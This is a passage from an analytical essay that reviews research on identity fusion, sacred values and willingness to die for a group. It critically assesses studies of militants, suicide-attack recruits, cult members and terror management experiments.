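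*Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* (Bautista, Fregenal and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the effect lasts. Its survey in Spain covered 22,826 people between 2017 and 2022, with new participants each year. On a scale from 0 to 6, average fusion with the country rose from 2.31 in 2019 to 2.72 in 2020, when COVID-19 arrived, then fell to 2.43 in 2021 and 2.21 in 2022. In Ukraine, average fusion on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.71 shortly before the Russian invasion of 2022, 0.89 soon after it began and 0.72 eight months later. Fusion there had faded even though the war and the suffering continued.

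Because each survey had different participants, the averages cannot show whether any individual's fusion lasted. The people who suffered most might have stayed fused while everyone else returned to normal. In Ukraine, the share of women in the sample also rose from 26% to 45%, and some of the most committed people may have been away fighting by the last survey. In an experiment by Bautista and colleagues, 423 students recalled either the worst months of the pandemic or a routine journey. They report that recalling the pandemic clearly increased fusion, but the averages they give, 2.59 for the pandemic and 2.37 for the journey, imply a weaker result. A difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

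Whitehouse holds that lasting fusion develops slowly, as people reflect on what they went through, and that a quick rise is temporary. The fading fits this view, and research in 35 Spanish prisons gives some support to the idea that fusion can last. Atran reports that jihadist prisoners described no loss of fusion with their group since their sentencing, nearly five years earlier on average, while members of violent gangs described a decline. Both kinds of prisoner lived apart from their comrades, so separation alone does not undo fusion. The jihadists put their values ahead of their group, which may be why their commitment lasted.

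### Fighters, supporters and sacred values

Atran calls someone a devoted actor if they are fused with a group and hold a sacred value that the group shares. In 2014 his team surveyed two Moroccan neighbourhoods from which young men had gone to join al-Qaeda and ISIS, and classed about a third of residents as devoted actors for the strict application of Islamic law. About a fifth of people in Gaza met the same description in early 2025, after 15 months of war. In Taiwan, 49% of the reservists, emergency workers and other key people surveyed in 2025 were devoted actors for democracy, compared with 12% in Spain.

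In Morocco and Gaza, only devoted actors, people who were fused with a group and held a sacred value, scored above the midpoint of the scale for costly sacrifices. So even in neighbourhoods known for militant recruitment, most people were more unwilling than willing to make such sacrifices. In Spain, devoted actors stayed below the midpoint even after being reminded of terrorist threats.

Martel and colleagues found no such combined effect in six studies. They point out that sacred values may matter most when groups are in open conflict, which their questions about guns and abortion did not emphasise. That could well be right, in which case findings from war zones may apply poorly to people at peace, and vice versa.

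Atran's team tests whether a value is sacred by checking whether people refuse to trade it. In some studies they offered people real money to write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper that would then be burned. They also checked whether people held out against offers of status and pressure from family. Earlier work had found that American students would trade many supposedly sacred values, for example to save many lives. Atran argues that fighters are different. On the front line in Iraq, his team found the greatest willingness to die among fighters of ISIS and the PKK, a secular Kurdish movement, and some said they would sacrifice even their families for the cause.

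He concludes that devoted actors do not decide by comparing costs and benefits. Part of the evidence comes from brain scans of Moroccan immigrants in Spain who supported armed jihad, and of supporters of Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistani militant group. When they considered sacrifices for sacred values rather than ordinary ones, brain areas associated with deliberation and cost-benefit reasoning were less active, while areas associated with subjective value and following rules were more active.

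The agent in the invented model always weighs gains against losses. A person might skip that comparison, or might give the cause so much weight that the comparison always favors it. Refusing money is consistent with both possibilities. The scans are too, because a brain area can serve several functions and someone who decided years ago has little left to deliberate about. Greater activity in areas that track value even suggests that the person does some weighing.

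Material offers can backfire, which is better evidence for Atran's view. In several studies, adding money to a peace deal that touched a sacred value increased support for violent opposition to the deal. If people were only weighing gains against losses, the money should have helped a little or made no difference. Most likely, they took it as an insult, which implies that they follow a rule against selling certain things.

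But people who refuse to trade a value for money may still be swayed by fear of death when deciding whether to die for it. Many of the recruits whom Merari's team studied were devout and had agreed to die, yet one went home when he thought of his mother's grief, and others grew more afraid as they neared the target. Nobody tested whether their values were sacred in Atran's sense, so he could argue that the recruits who turned back were not devoted actors. Researchers could check that claim only if they identified devoted actors in advance.

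Atran's team also found that people who felt socially excluded began to treat some of their important values as sacred. A leader who persuades followers that the world has rejected them might therefore make them less willing to compromise on their values, without arguing for the values themselves.

### Love of the group or belief?

Whitehouse, in *Dying for the group*, argues that people die for one another out of "a particularly intense love of the group" rather than because of doctrine. People whose identity is fused with a group respond to a threat to their comrades as others would to a threat to their family. He notes that secular organisations carried out most suicide attacks until 2000. He also cites a survey of Palestinian Muslims in which people who went to the mosque more often were more willing to die for their religion and more supportive of suicide attacks, but people who prayed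 more often were not. Whitehouse reasons that if belief were the cause, private devotion should matter as much as gathering with others.

The mosque finding doesn't clearly separate the effect of loyalty from that of beliefs about martyrdom. People who attend a mosque hear sermons as well as meet fellow worshippers, so attendance could spread both. Frequent prayer shows that someone is devout, but it doesn't show what they think happens to martyrs.

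The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Dying for your group, or for your ideas?* that love of a group cannot explain why a whole group would die together. A soldier may die to save comrades, but the deaths of the Heaven's Gate members left nobody to benefit and make sense only if the members expected a spacecraft to collect them. Boudry also mentions attackers who radicalized alone online and never shared an ordeal with anyone. Many sports fans, meanwhile, love their group intensely without dying for it.

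In his published reply, Whitehouse asks whether any member of Heaven's Gate or Peoples Temple would have killed themselves if all the others had decided against it. He says that coercion and peer pressure could explain such deaths, and that psychologists have found that belief alone predicts behaviour poorly and often serves as a justification afterwards. In response to the point about fans, he adds that fusion leads to self-sacrifice only when the group is in danger. He accepts that lone attackers may fuse with a set of ideas they find online, but wants more evidence.

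Coercion is a good explanation for the deaths at Jonestown, where armed guards surrounded the settlement, but a weaker one for those at Heaven's Gate, whose members were free to leave. Chuck Humphrey, a former member of Heaven's Gate, killed himself 11 months after the others, with no group around to pressure him. Grief for his friends alone might explain his death, though, so it isn't clear that doctrine led to it.

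If people can fuse with ideas, the two positions are close, because loving an idea is hard to distinguish from believing it. Atran's team tried to separate loyalty to the group from loyalty to the value by asking people to imagine that their group had given up the value they shared. The most devoted chose to keep the value and reject the group, which supports Boudry's position. Whitehouse replies more generally that nobody has shown sacred values leading to self-sacrifice without fusion, and that the theory does not explain how values become sacred. The finding about social exclusion is at best a partial answer to the second objection.

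Boudry's and Whitehouse's explanations imply that the survival drive fails in different ways. Someone who dies out of love may fully expect to stop existing, but the love outweighs the drive, whereas the drive has less to oppose in someone who believes that death leads to paradise. Al-Owhali, the Nairobi attacker who ran away when he decided that his death would no longer count as martyrdom, fits the second pattern, if his account is true. Whitehouse also describes a case in between, suggesting that for highly fused people the survival of the group is a kind of personal immortality. They can think that something of themselves will continue without believing in an afterlife, but they lose that comfort when the whole group is about to die.

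### Reminders of death

Terror management theory predicts that people who have just thought about dying may become less careful with their lives. According to the theory, people cope with knowing that they will die by holding on to a view of the world in which their lives have lasting meaning, so a reminder of death makes them defend that view harder.

In 2006 Tom Pyszczynski and colleagues published an experiment in which Iranian university students answered questions about either their own death or another unpleasant subject. They then read statements from two fellow students, one who supported martyrdom attacks on the United States and one who opposed them. Students asked about the other subject preferred the opponent, while those asked about death preferred the supporter and said they were more likely to consider taking part in such attacks.

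Later research has cast doubt on the wider theory. Many Labs 4, a project in which 21 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment from 1994, tested whether thinking about death makes Americans more favourable to someone who praises their country. It found little or no effect, even in laboratories that had advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory, including Pyszczynski, replied that some laboratories had recruited fewer people than the plan required, and that the effect appeared when they excluded those laboratories. The project did not test support for martyrdom, so it does not refute the Iranian result. But that result comes from a single experiment, which is weak support for a surprising claim when a simpler version of the effect is so hard to reproduce.

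Martel and colleagues came closer to testing self-sacrifice. In the third of their six studies, some participants wrote about their death, the goals they hoped to reach before it and the legacy they would leave, while others wrote about fish. Both groups were about equally willing to fight and die for their position on guns. The study had 113 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Terror management theorists would also object that the task was rather uplifting, and that reminders of death are supposed to work after a delay, once people have stopped thinking about it. Still, there is no good evidence that making people think about death weakens their wish to live.

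### From answers to real risks

Swann and colleagues begin their paper with two teachers. When an earthquake struck his school in China, Fan Meizhong ran out ahead of his pupils, and he later wrote that he had known he should help them. Liviu Librescu held a classroom door shut against a gunman at Virginia Tech in 2007 so that his students could escape, and was killed. The two men might have given similar answers to a questionnaire about right and wrong.

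Questionnaires about fusion predict some real behaviour. In experiments, strongly fused Spaniards gave more of their own money to compatriots in need, though this was a small sacrifice and didn't require overcoming a fear of death. In the Libyan civil war, militiamen fused with their battalion were more likely to have volunteered for the front line than for supply and support work. Atran's team likewise checked what fighters in Iraq said against casualties and time at the front.

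These field studies are the best evidence that the answers mean something, but the researchers questioned men who had already been fighting. On Whitehouse's own theory, shared danger creates fusion, so the men's fusion may be a result of going to the front rather than the reason they went. Researchers could separate the two by measuring fusion in new recruits and then recording who volunteers for dangerous duty. Even then, they would learn about accepting a risk of death rather than certain death. Whitehouse thinks the line between risking one's life and giving it is hard to draw, and cites an estimate that only one in ten people survived an act of the kind that earned the Victoria Cross, Britain's highest award for bravery in battle. That figure may exaggerate the danger, since a death can itself make an act more likely to earn the medal.

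People who know what certain death would involve seem more reluctant than people answering a dilemma. In the first trolley experiment, 27 of 62 students (44%) said they would die for five strangers from their own country. Most of the Palestinian commanders whom Merari's team interviewed were unwilling to die in a suicide attack, although all of them had risked their lives for their cause. The comparison is loose, because saving five people and killing enemies are different aims. Even people who agree to die and make actual plans may back out. More than a third of the recruits in Merari's court records did, although a survey on the day they agreed would presumably have counted them all as willing.
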